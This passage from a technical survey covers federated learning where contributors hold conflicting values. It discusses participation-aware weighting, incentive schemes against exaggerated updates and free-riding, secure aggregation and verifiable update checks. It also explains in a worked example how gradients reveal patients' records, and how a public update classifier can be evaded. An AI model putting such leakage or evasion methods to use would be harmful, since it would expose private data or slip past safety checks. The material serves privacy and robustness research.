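Squaring the shortfalls favors many small ones over a few large ones, which is odd when any shortfall can make a client leave. In the example, ignoring the margin, equal weights leave all ten clients 4.5 points short, and the squares add up to 202.5. Giving four clients 25% each would satisfy those four but leave the other six 10 points short, for a total of 600. The server therefore chooses equal weights and loses all ten clients instead of six.

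As a fallback when clients' demands conflict, the FedUCA server picks one client at random, gives it enough weight to pass its threshold, and divides the rest among the others. A client that declines keeps training its own model and can return in a later round. Meanwhile, the server continues to use that client's last update.

The full method also adds randomness. The server plans several sets of weights (five in the experiments) and mixes them in random proportions s_i, giving client *k* the weight α_k = Σ s_i r_k^i. The server requires the average of the client's accuracies across the sets, Σ s_i u_k(r_k^i), to reach the threshold. Because the curve bends downwards, the accuracy at the average weight is at least as high as this average. For example, suppose a client has a weight of 0 in one set and 50% in another, and the server mixes the two equally. The accuracies, 60% and 77.5%, average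 68.75%, which is below the threshold. But the client's actual weight is 25%, which gives an accuracy of 71.9%, so the client stays.

Yashwanth and colleagues argue that this surplus can satisfy clients when no single set of weights could. That can't be literally true, since the server applies a single set, a mixture in random proportions, and could have chosen it directly. Still, the randomness helped on CIFAR-10, where participation was 53% with five sets of weights and 29% with one. Perhaps it changes which clients the server favours from round to round, so that the same ones don't fall just short of their demands every time.

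### Retention and accuracy

The researchers tested FedUCA on three sets of pictures and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic. They gave each client pictures from only some of the classes, so that it could train a decent model alone but could still gain from collaborating. Clients had the same right to decline under the competing methods, which included IncFL, an earlier method designed to encourage participation. Each cell below shows average participation, then the shared model's accuracy, both in percent. The picture results are for the more uneven of two ways of dividing the data.

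| Dataset | Clients | FedUCA | IncFL | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 53.0 / 66.9 | 10.3 / 32.4 | 11.3 / 16.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 53.0 / 83.2 | 35.1 / 37.1 | 5.4 / 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 54.0 / 42.5 | 1.5 / 4.2 | 1.6 / 4.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10 | 66.0 / 48.3 | 7.0 / 14.3 | 6.5 / 16.3 |

FedAvg fails here because averaging very different models produces poor shared models in the first rounds. Most clients reject them, so the server gets fewer updates and the next model is worse. Much of the damage happens at the start. Requiring every client to take part in the first five rounds raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.6% to 47.7%. On the more even split of CIFAR-100, this version came within 1.2 points of FedUCA.

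The comparison also favours FedUCA somewhat. Its clients judge the model by their fitted curves, which are slightly optimistic, while the other methods' clients test the actual shared model. When FedUCA's clients tested the actual model on CIFAR-10, participation fell to 40% and accuracy to 58%, still far ahead of the methods in the table. With a different threshold, shared by all methods, FedUCA did about as well as FedAvg after compulsory rounds on the more uneven data (44% participation against 43%) and much better on the more even data (33% against 5%). FedUCA does keep more clients, but how many more depends on how the clients judge the model. Even in its best results on images, nearly half the clients decline to take part in an average round.

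### From accuracy to moral limits

The basic arrangement carries over to values. Each party states a requirement and leaves if the model doesn't meet it. The server could use the same constraint, with a score on insurance questions in place of accuracy. But three features of FedUCA would cause problems.

The most obvious difficulty is the slack variable t_k, which lets a model fall short of a contributor's demand. A hospital that gets 69% accuracy instead of 70% may decide that the difference is too small to matter, but one that forbids insurance scoring may not accept a model that does even a little of it. The server could fix t_k at zero for such limits and allow slack only for accuracy. The problem might then have no solution, but the group would learn that it can't keep everyone before the hospital leaves.

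Comparing the shared model with the client's own also makes less sense for a prohibition. The hospital gains accuracy from other clients' data, which is why its curve peaks in the middle. It gains nothing from them on insurance scoring, because its own model has never trained on the subject and will nearly always comply better than a shared one. If compliance were the only criterion, the hospital should always leave. It would need an absolute limit, such as a maximum score on a set of insurance questions, together with the usual comparison for accuracy. The server controls only how much weight each update gets, so it can dilute the insurer's update but can't remove the objectionable part unless it gives the insurer no weight at all.

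When a client skips a round, the server reuses that client's old updates, which is a sensible way to keep training steady. It would be a poor way to treat a principal who has left in protest, because the model would keep moving in the direction of that principal's last contribution.

### Two ways to lose contributors

A value check can reduce the contributions a group receives. All-profile screening tends to do this by filtering out updates, while own-profile screening tends to let in updates that make other principals leave.

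Suppose ten contributors train a model, and a checker scores each update from 0 to 1 by how much it improves insurance scoring. Four hospitals send updates that score 0. Two other contributors send updates that score 0.2, two send updates that score 0.4, and two insurers send updates that score 0.6 and 0.9. Only the hospitals object to any of these updates. Three of them will leave if the server accepts an update that scores above 0.5, and the fourth will leave if it accepts one that scores above 0.1.

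| Highest score accepted | Updates rejected | Hospitals that leave | Contributors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Each tighter setting of the filter keeps more hospitals but rejects more updates. The moderate limit keeps the most contributors, but only because three hospitals happen to have the same tolerance. If all four had insisted on 0.1, the moderate limit would have been the worst choice, rejecting both insurers and still losing every hospital. A group therefore has to know its members' tolerances before it sets the filter. Contributors whose updates never pass will probably leave too, particularly in a cooperative like Yoon's that pays them nothing.

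Departures can also cause more departures, because a model with fewer contributors is usually worth less to those who remain. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, call this a domino exit. In their model, each contributor joins a round if the expected gain exceeds its private cutoff, and the gain depends on how many took part in the previous round. Suppose five of ten contributors stay only while at least eight take part, and the other five only while at least six do. If a new filter drives out two contributors, the remaining eight stay. If it drives out three, those who need eight also leave. At most five contributors are then left, fewer than the six they need, so they leave too.

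Kim and colleagues suggest that the server monitor participation and, if it falls, switch automatically to more cautious rules before the tipping point. For a value filter, it isn't clear which rules would be cautious, because loosening the filter could bring back the insurers but drive out the hospitals.

### Whether contributors tell the truth

FedUCA assumes that clients report their curves and thresholds honestly. A client that exaggerated its threshold might get more weight. Yashwanth and colleagues tested what happens on CIFAR-10 when all clients raise their thresholds together and act on them. A 5% increase cut participation from 53% to 40% and accuracy from 66.9% to 63.9%. A 10% increase cut participation to 1.3%, and the model did hardly better than guessing. This shows that exaggeration is bad for the group. The researchers did not test whether it is bad for a client who exaggerates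 while the others are honest, and they don't claim that honesty is a client's best strategy.

Clients can also gain by exaggerating their updates, even if they care only about their own accuracy. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients and a one-parameter model. The first client's ideal value is 0 and the third's is 2. Training settles at 1.25 if all four send honest gradients, but at 0.94 if the first client triples its gradients. This lowers the first client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third's from 3.69 to 5.39.

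Their remedy is to charge each client for sending a longer update than the others. If m_i is the update from client *i*, and there are *N* clients, the client pays

$$p_i = C\Big(\lVert m_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\Big)$$

where *C* sets the size of the charge and a negative result means that the client receives money. Suppose three clients would each honestly send an update of length 1, and one of them triples it. That client pays 8*C* and the other two receive 4*C* each. The payments always sum to zero, so the server has no interest of its own in them.

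Chakarov and colleagues prove that a client's best strategy is close to honesty when everyone else is honest, the loss is bowl-shaped and each client sends one gradient per round. They also tested the rule on handwritten characters, tweets and Shakespeare's plays, with one client exaggerating and two honest, using networks for which the proof doesn't hold. Without payments, exaggeration helped the client, though only marginally on the tweets. Large enough payments removed this benefit, as they also did under FedAvg and a median rule.

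The proof covers clients that enlarge their updates or add noise to them, but not clients that send less than they should. The payment rule rewards those clients, and one that sends nothing would receive the largest payment. An honest contributor with unusual data would have to pay. In the earlier rare-disease example, hospital E's update has a squared length of 4.64 and the others average 1.01, so E would pay 3.63*C* for sending an honest update. A group that wants to keep its minorities could hardly use the rule unchanged. The rule also doesn't help detect a false value profile, because a principal can lie about what it forbids without making its update any longer.

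Free-riding is a different kind of dishonesty. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies parties that each need the model to reach a certain accuracy on their own data and want to supply as few examples as possible. Suppose Alice's data is 98% of one kind and 2% of another, and Bob's is the reverse. If each supplies one example, the pair covers both kinds about 96% of the time. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice has to keep sampling until she finds the rare kind, which takes about 50 examples on average. Neither can then do better by changing only their own contribution, so the wasteful arrangement persists.

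Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner calculate how much data each party should supply and reimburse its exact cost. They prove that the parties then have no reason to misrepresent their data, since free-riding no longer saves them money. A cooperative could similarly compensate members for income they lose to their own filters, which would remove the temptation to understate their values. But the cost of a labelled example is easier to verify than a moral objection, so members might invent objections to collect the compensation.

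Contributors can also work towards whatever the server measures. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST with 30 clients, 30% of which discarded their examples of five kinds of clothing and trained for a public test on the other five. Accuracy on the public test rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy on the discarded kinds fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. If a server published the questions it uses to check for insurance scoring, contributors could similarly train the model to fail only those questions.

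Hidden tests and penalties are the usual defenses against gaming. Kim and colleagues tried both in a simulation where 30% of clients gamed the score. Shifting most of the weight from public to hidden tests cut the gap between the score and the real benefit from 0.058 to 0.011, but participation fell from 67% to 60% and the real benefit fell slightly. Making penalties five times as strong barely affected participation and recovered little of the lost benefit.

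They also argue that there is a range of penalties strong enough to deter gaming but mild enough to preserve useful cooperation. However, their proof does not guarantee that such a range exists in every case, so a group could find that any penalty that deters gaming also drives away honest members who work together.

### Splitting into groups

Members with incompatible demands don't have to share a single model. In 2019, Sattler and colleagues introduced clustered federated learning, an early method for dividing them automatically. The server trains one model for everyone until it stops improving. If individual clients' updates are still large at that point, the server compares the updates' directions and splits the clients into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the highest similarity between any two clients in different groups. Each group continues training separately, and the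 server can split it again.

Sattler and colleagues tested this with 20 clients in four groups that labeled the same kinds of CIFAR-10 pictures differently. The shared model stalled at about 20% accuracy. After three splits, every client had a model with close to 60% accuracy. In a second test, clients held news articles on four topics. Splitting the clients lowered perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, from 42 to below 36.

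The drawback of splitting clients into groups is that the groups no longer learn from each other's data. Sattler and colleagues warn that splitting clients who could have shared a model usually makes their models worse, although the server can return to the joint model if this happens.

When clients' values conflict, the method separates them too late. Each group starts from the parameters that everyone trained together, so a hospital that separates from an insurer in round 50 keeps whatever the insurer's updates added to the model in the first 49 rounds. The method also groups clients by their updates, so two hospitals with similar patients but opposite views on insurance would stay in the same group. A cooperative could avoid both problems by asking members for their limits and forming the groups from them before training starts.

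### Modules that owners can withdraw

Splitting forces a choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to share most of a language model while keeping each owner's contribution separate. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which some layers contain several alternative modules and a router selects which ones process each piece of text.

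Each data owner starts from the same public model, copies the relevant layers, and trains the copy on its own data while the public model runs alongside it, frozen. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to identify the kind of text the owner's module is good at. Because all the owners train against the same frozen model, their modules can work together even though no owner has seen another's data. The operator combines the modules by putting them side by side and stacking their lists into one router, and removes a contribution by deleting its module and list.

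Shi and colleagues compared this with ordinary joint training, using public text and three other datasets. The scores are averages over 24 tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model only | 36.9 |
| Joint training on half of all the data, same computation as FlexOlmo | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

Separation therefore lowers the score by 3.7 points compared with unrestricted training on the same data, but does not lower it if the group has a fixed amount of computation. However, using the model takes more computation. A later version with three modules needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model of the same base size. It scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the ordinary model.

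Removing a module trained on news made the model worse at writing news but changed its performance on other tasks little. Deleting a module removes its data's influence almost completely, because no other module has trained on that data. The version in the table also tunes the router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data, which could leave a slight trace. Without this step the score is 46.7. FedAvg can't remove a contributor's influence this way because it blends every contribution into the same parameters.

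Being able to leave out individual modules lets a group respect limits on use, which no filter on updates can enforce. A hospital that objects to military customers can have the cooperative leave its module out of any model sold to an army. An owner whose licence expires can withdraw. Shi and colleagues give the example of a module trained on toxic text. Researchers could switch it on to detect abuse, while the public version would leave it out. Two principals with opposite demands can also each use a version that suits them.

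These protections depend on whoever assembles the model. Anyone who has all the modules can combine them as they like, so the hospital would have to trust the cooperative not to hand over the hospital's module. The module also reveals a little of its training data. The researchers could reproduce 0.7% of a sample of mathematical documents from FlexOlmo with the mathematics module, compared with 1.6% from a model trained on them and 0.1% from a model not trained on them.

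Keeping modules separate doesn't help a principal who wants no model to have a particular ability. The insurer can still train an insurance-scoring module and use it with the public model, and the hospital can only refuse to contribute to it. Checking modules individually may also miss what they can do together. On nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7. The models produced from each of the seven added datasets scored lower when used alone, but the combined model scored 70.8. Similarly, a module trained on disease data and another trained on pricing data might together score insurance applicants better than either could alone. Seven optional modules allow 128 possible models, and the group would have to test each one it meant to release.

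## Checking updates that the server cannot see

Many of the checks described so far need each contributor's individual update. The LoRA classifier scores updates one at a time, and Yoon's payment formula applies each one to a copy of the model. But an update can reveal the records used to compute it, so many systems hide individual updates from the server.

A simple model shows how the leak works. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk by multiplying age and blood pressure each by a weight, then adding the two results and a constant. A hospital trains it on one patient, aged 70 with a blood pressure of 140, and the prediction is 0.5 too high. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 0.5 × 70 = 35 for the first weight, 0.5 × 140 = 70 for the second and 0.5 for the constant. Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's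 age and blood pressure.

Reconstructing training data from updates takes more work for larger networks. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack. The attacker starts with a random input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the input until its gradient matches the real one. This requires the model's current parameters, which the server has. In the paper's experiments, adding noise to the updates made reconstruction much harder and moderately reduced accuracy. A server could then inspect the noisy updates, but the noise may also hide what a value check is meant to detect.

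### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation hides the updates without adding lasting noise. In the common version, each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose A, B and C have updates 3, 5 and −2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −10 becomes 90. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 25.

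| Contributor | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 40 + 17 | 60 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 25 | 90 |
| C | −2 − 17 − 25 | 56 |

The numbers sent add up to 206, which wraps around to 6, the sum of the three updates. The server learns nothing from any single number, because a random mask can turn any update into any number from 0 to 99. If C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks, the server gets 50 from A and B instead of their true sum, 8. In real systems, contributors therefore store pieces of their secrets with one another, so that those still connected can help remove the leftover masks.

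The server can still test the new model or correct the combined update. It can't tell who sent a bad update, remove only that one, or run FedPCD, which needs a separate direction from each client.

### Contributors that check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets contributors verify one another's hidden updates. Each contributor splits its update into shares using Shamir secret sharing. To hide the number 5, for example, it might choose the line 5 + 3x and give three other contributors the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Finding where the line starts, at x = 0, takes two shares, so no one can work out the hidden number from a single share. If another contributor hides 2 with the line 2 + 4x, its shares are 6, 10 and 14. Each holder adds its two shares, giving 14, 21 and 28. These sums lie on the line 7 + 7x, which starts at 7, the correct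 total. EIFFeL uses curves that take more points to determine, so that dishonest contributors can't pool their shares to recover an update.

The contributor also has to prove that its update passes a published test. It writes the test as a series of additions and multiplications, then encodes the inputs to the multiplications as two polynomials, f and g, and the results as a third, h. The others use their shares to check whether f × g = h at a random point. If the contributor has cheated, the two sides almost certainly differ there. In the experiments, the chance of accepting a false proof was around one in a trillion. EIFFeL then adds up only the updates that pass, and it works as long as fewer than about a third of the contributors are dishonest.

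Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four tests: a limit on the update's length, a limit on its distance from a reference update, and two measures of how closely its direction matches a reference. With 100 clients, a round took 2.4 seconds for a small digit classifier. For a network with 273,000 parameters, it took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB of communication per client, even after the researchers compressed the updates to 10,000 numbers. The compression also reduced accuracy by about 7%.

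EIFFeL can combine several tests in one verification, which would suit all-profile screening. Each test returns zero if the update passes. The server checks a randomly weighted sum of the results, which is almost certainly nonzero if any test fails. Ten principals could each supply a test, but each would have to publish its test.

### Contributors that prove limits to the server

In *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), each contributor first sends the server a commitment, which fixes the contents of its update without revealing them. The contributor then proves directly to the server that the committed update is the one in its masked message and that the numbers in it are within a limit.

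The proof of the limit uses a neat piece of number theory. To show that a hidden whole number x is between 0 and 10, the contributor computes 4x(10 − x) + 1 and shows that it is the sum of three squares. For x = 3, this gives 85 = 9² + 2² + 0². For x = 12, it gives −95, which can't be a sum of squares. The squares stay hidden too. (The contributor must also show that none of these numbers is large enough to wrap around.)

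ACORN requires far less communication than EIFFeL. For 100 clients and updates of 10,000 numbers, ACORN-detect, the simpler of its two versions, sends 47 KB per client, compared with 94 MB for EIFFeL. For the largest model that Bell and colleagues trained, which had 818,000 parameters, proving a limit on the update's length raised the client's time per round from 285 to 520 seconds, including training, but added only about 1% to communication. ACORN-detect has to abandon the round if it detects a cheating client. ACORN-robust removes that client's update and continues, but needs more rounds of messages.

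*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduces the number of message rounds to three, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 for ACORN-robust. Most of the reduction comes from the server spending less time waiting for slow clients. Armadillo still checks only the update's length and its largest entry, and it was tested only on updates of up to about 16,000 numbers. It also relies on a committee of 512 clients to unmask the sum, so a cooperative of ten hospitals couldn't use it as configured.

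Ma and colleagues leave out large language models because they consider it generally impractical to train them this way. That reason looks weak now that groups have jointly trained models with billions of parameters. Contributors can also already hide LoRA updates with *FedShield-LLM* (2025), which encrypts them so that the server can add them up without reading them.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends what contributors can prove about a hidden update. Contributors prove limits on both the update's length and its similarity to a reference direction, using proofs designed to withstand quantum computers.

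### From length to values

A limit on an update's length can't express most values. The updates (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) both have length 1, so if one teaches a model insurance scoring and the other removes it, both pass or both fail. Testing an update's similarity to a reference is more useful. The test checks a value if the reference is a direction that represents insurance scoring, but if the reference is the group's previous update, it may reject an update from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

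Tao and colleagues' LoRA classifier is close to such a test. It flags an update *x* when its score reaches 0.8, which is the same as

$$\langle a, x\rangle \ge (\ln 4 - c)\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where *a* and *c* are the classifier's learned numbers. Checking this takes one inner product and one length, which EIFFeL's similarity tests already compute.

No published system appears to have timed a value classifier on a hidden update, but ACORN's measurements allow a rough estimate. For a weight matrix 4,096 numbers wide and a LoRA update of rank 8 (its thin matrices are 8 numbers across), the classifier reads 32,768 numbers. ACORN needs 9.5 seconds on one laptop processor core to mask that many numbers and prove that each is within a limit. The contributor would also have to link the proof to its whole update. If the update changes one such matrix in each of 32 layers, it has about 2.1 million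 numbers. ACORN takes 296 seconds for half that many, so the total would be about ten minutes per round, which a hospital with a decent server could manage.

The classifier would have to be public, so a contributor could remove the direction *a* from its update and pass the test, perhaps without losing the harmful behaviour.

Testing the changed model's answers would be harder to evade but would take far more computation. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 800 billion multiplications to produce a 100-word answer, compared with about 33,000 to compute the length of the classifier's input. Proof systems have shortcuts for this kind of arithmetic, so the work of proving it wouldn't rise in proportion, but the gap is still very large. *VeriLoRA* (2025) shows that such proofs are possible for models with billions of parameters. It proves that a contributor carried out LoRA fine-tuning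 correctly, without revealing the data, though it names proving time and hardware as things still to improve. Proving that training was correct also doesn't show that it was acceptable, since an insurer can correctly fine-tune a model on insurance scoring. For now, proofs look feasible for a simple classifier but not for a model's behaviour in every round.

### Paying for updates that nobody else can see

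Secure aggregation also prevents the server from calculating what each member contributed. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, start from the fact that each member knows its own update U_i. It can therefore add U_i to the old model M₀ or subtract it from the new model M, and test the results on a shared test set. If v is a model's score on that test, the member computes

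$$\alpha_i = \tfrac12\Big(\big[v(M)-v(M-U_i)\big]+\big[v(M_0+U_i)-v(M_0)\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket is what the group would lose without the member, and the second is essentially Yoon's contribution. Fair-Private pays members in proportion to α_i. It distributes the whole amount, pays equal contributors equally and gives nothing to a member that adds nothing. But members report their own scores, so they can inflate them.

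Everybody-Else tries to prevent this by basing each member's score on what the others report. Each member j reports how much better the new model is than one with only j's update, plus how much the others achieve without j. The total of these two numbers is e_j, and member i's score is proportional to the sum of everyone else's e_j.

The example of the three-member cooperative shows how payments differ between the methods. A sent its full update, B sent a filtered one, and C withheld its whole update because of its values. The last column shows what happens if C falsely reports zero.

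| Member | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Everybody-Else, C reports zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 44% | 39% |
| B | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| C | 0% | 25% | 50% |

Everybody-Else pays C a quarter of the revenue for sending nothing, which breaks Yoon's rule that blocked updates earn no credit. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept that the method can pay members who add nothing, in exchange for resistance to manipulation. But that resistance applies only to a member's score before the final division. C's false report lowers the other members' scores, so C's share of a fixed sum doubles. The paper warns that members can lower one another's scores this way, and suggests screening out unusual reports or using a median.

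The formula also narrows the differences between shares. If all reports are zero or positive, each member of a group of N can receive at most 1/(N − 1) of the total. In a group of ten, the maximum is about 11%, compared with an equal share of 10%.

Both methods rank members well. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared them with an approximation of the Shapley value on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10. With nine clients, the rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.95 for both methods, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for a score that uses only the first bracket of α_i. With 15 clients, the correlations for both methods were still at least 0.84. Their similar results are expected because e_i equals twice the group's total gain minus 2α_i, so honest reports should put members in the same order under both. A cooperative could use either method to find its weakest contributors, but it would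 need some defence against false reports before basing payments on the scores.

### Whom the members have to trust

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by letting the server see every update but requiring it to prove to everyone else that it applied the agreed filter. The server compares each update's direction with the sum of all the updates, excludes those below a similarity threshold and averages the rest. Contributors publish commitments to their updates beforehand, so the server can't quietly replace one. The proofs take minutes to produce and check, and under attack the method lost less than 4% of accuracy on average. The proofs also conceal which updates the server excluded, which gives attackers less to learn from but might also keep an honest hospital from finding out that its update failed.

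| Who checks | Who else sees the update | What the other members must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor, without proof | Nobody | The contributor's word |
| The server, using the contributor's proof (ACORN-robust, Armadillo) | Nobody | That the server follows the protocol |
| Other contributors and the server (EIFFeL) | Nobody | That fewer than about a third of contributors are dishonest |
| The server, with a public proof | The server | That the server keeps the updates confidential |
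| Two independent servers | Neither server alone | That the two don't collude |

An outside auditor could run one of the two servers, but it would have to be independent. Ma and colleagues point out that independence is hard to ensure when one organisation owns both servers.

EIFFeL also assumes that whoever runs the server wants to enforce the test, because they have no reason to accept updates that damage their own model. This is reasonable when the test screens for sabotage but not when it screens for values, since an insurer running the server may want to accept an insurance-scoring update. The other members should therefore repeat the final check themselves, which they can do because EIFFeL posts the evidence publicly.

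None of these arrangements keeps the value profile secret. EIFFeL needs a public test, and a proof that a server applied a rule is of little use to members who do not know the rule. But a hospital's list of forbidden uses might reveal a legal dispute or a planned product, and a profile learned from staff members' ratings might expose their moral or political views. Members could compute the test jointly without revealing either the update or the profile. However, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reject computing the whole aggregation jointly as impractical, because each multiplication generally needs another exchange of messages.

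In the scheme for correcting combined updates, a principal sends the server only a direction to protect. That direction is the gradient of the principal's test, so the attack that recovers patients' records from an update might also recover the test questions. The principal can avoid this by testing each new shared model on its own machines and reporting only whether it passes. But it would then learn that the model had become better at insurance scoring without learning whose update was responsible, so the group would have to undo the whole round.
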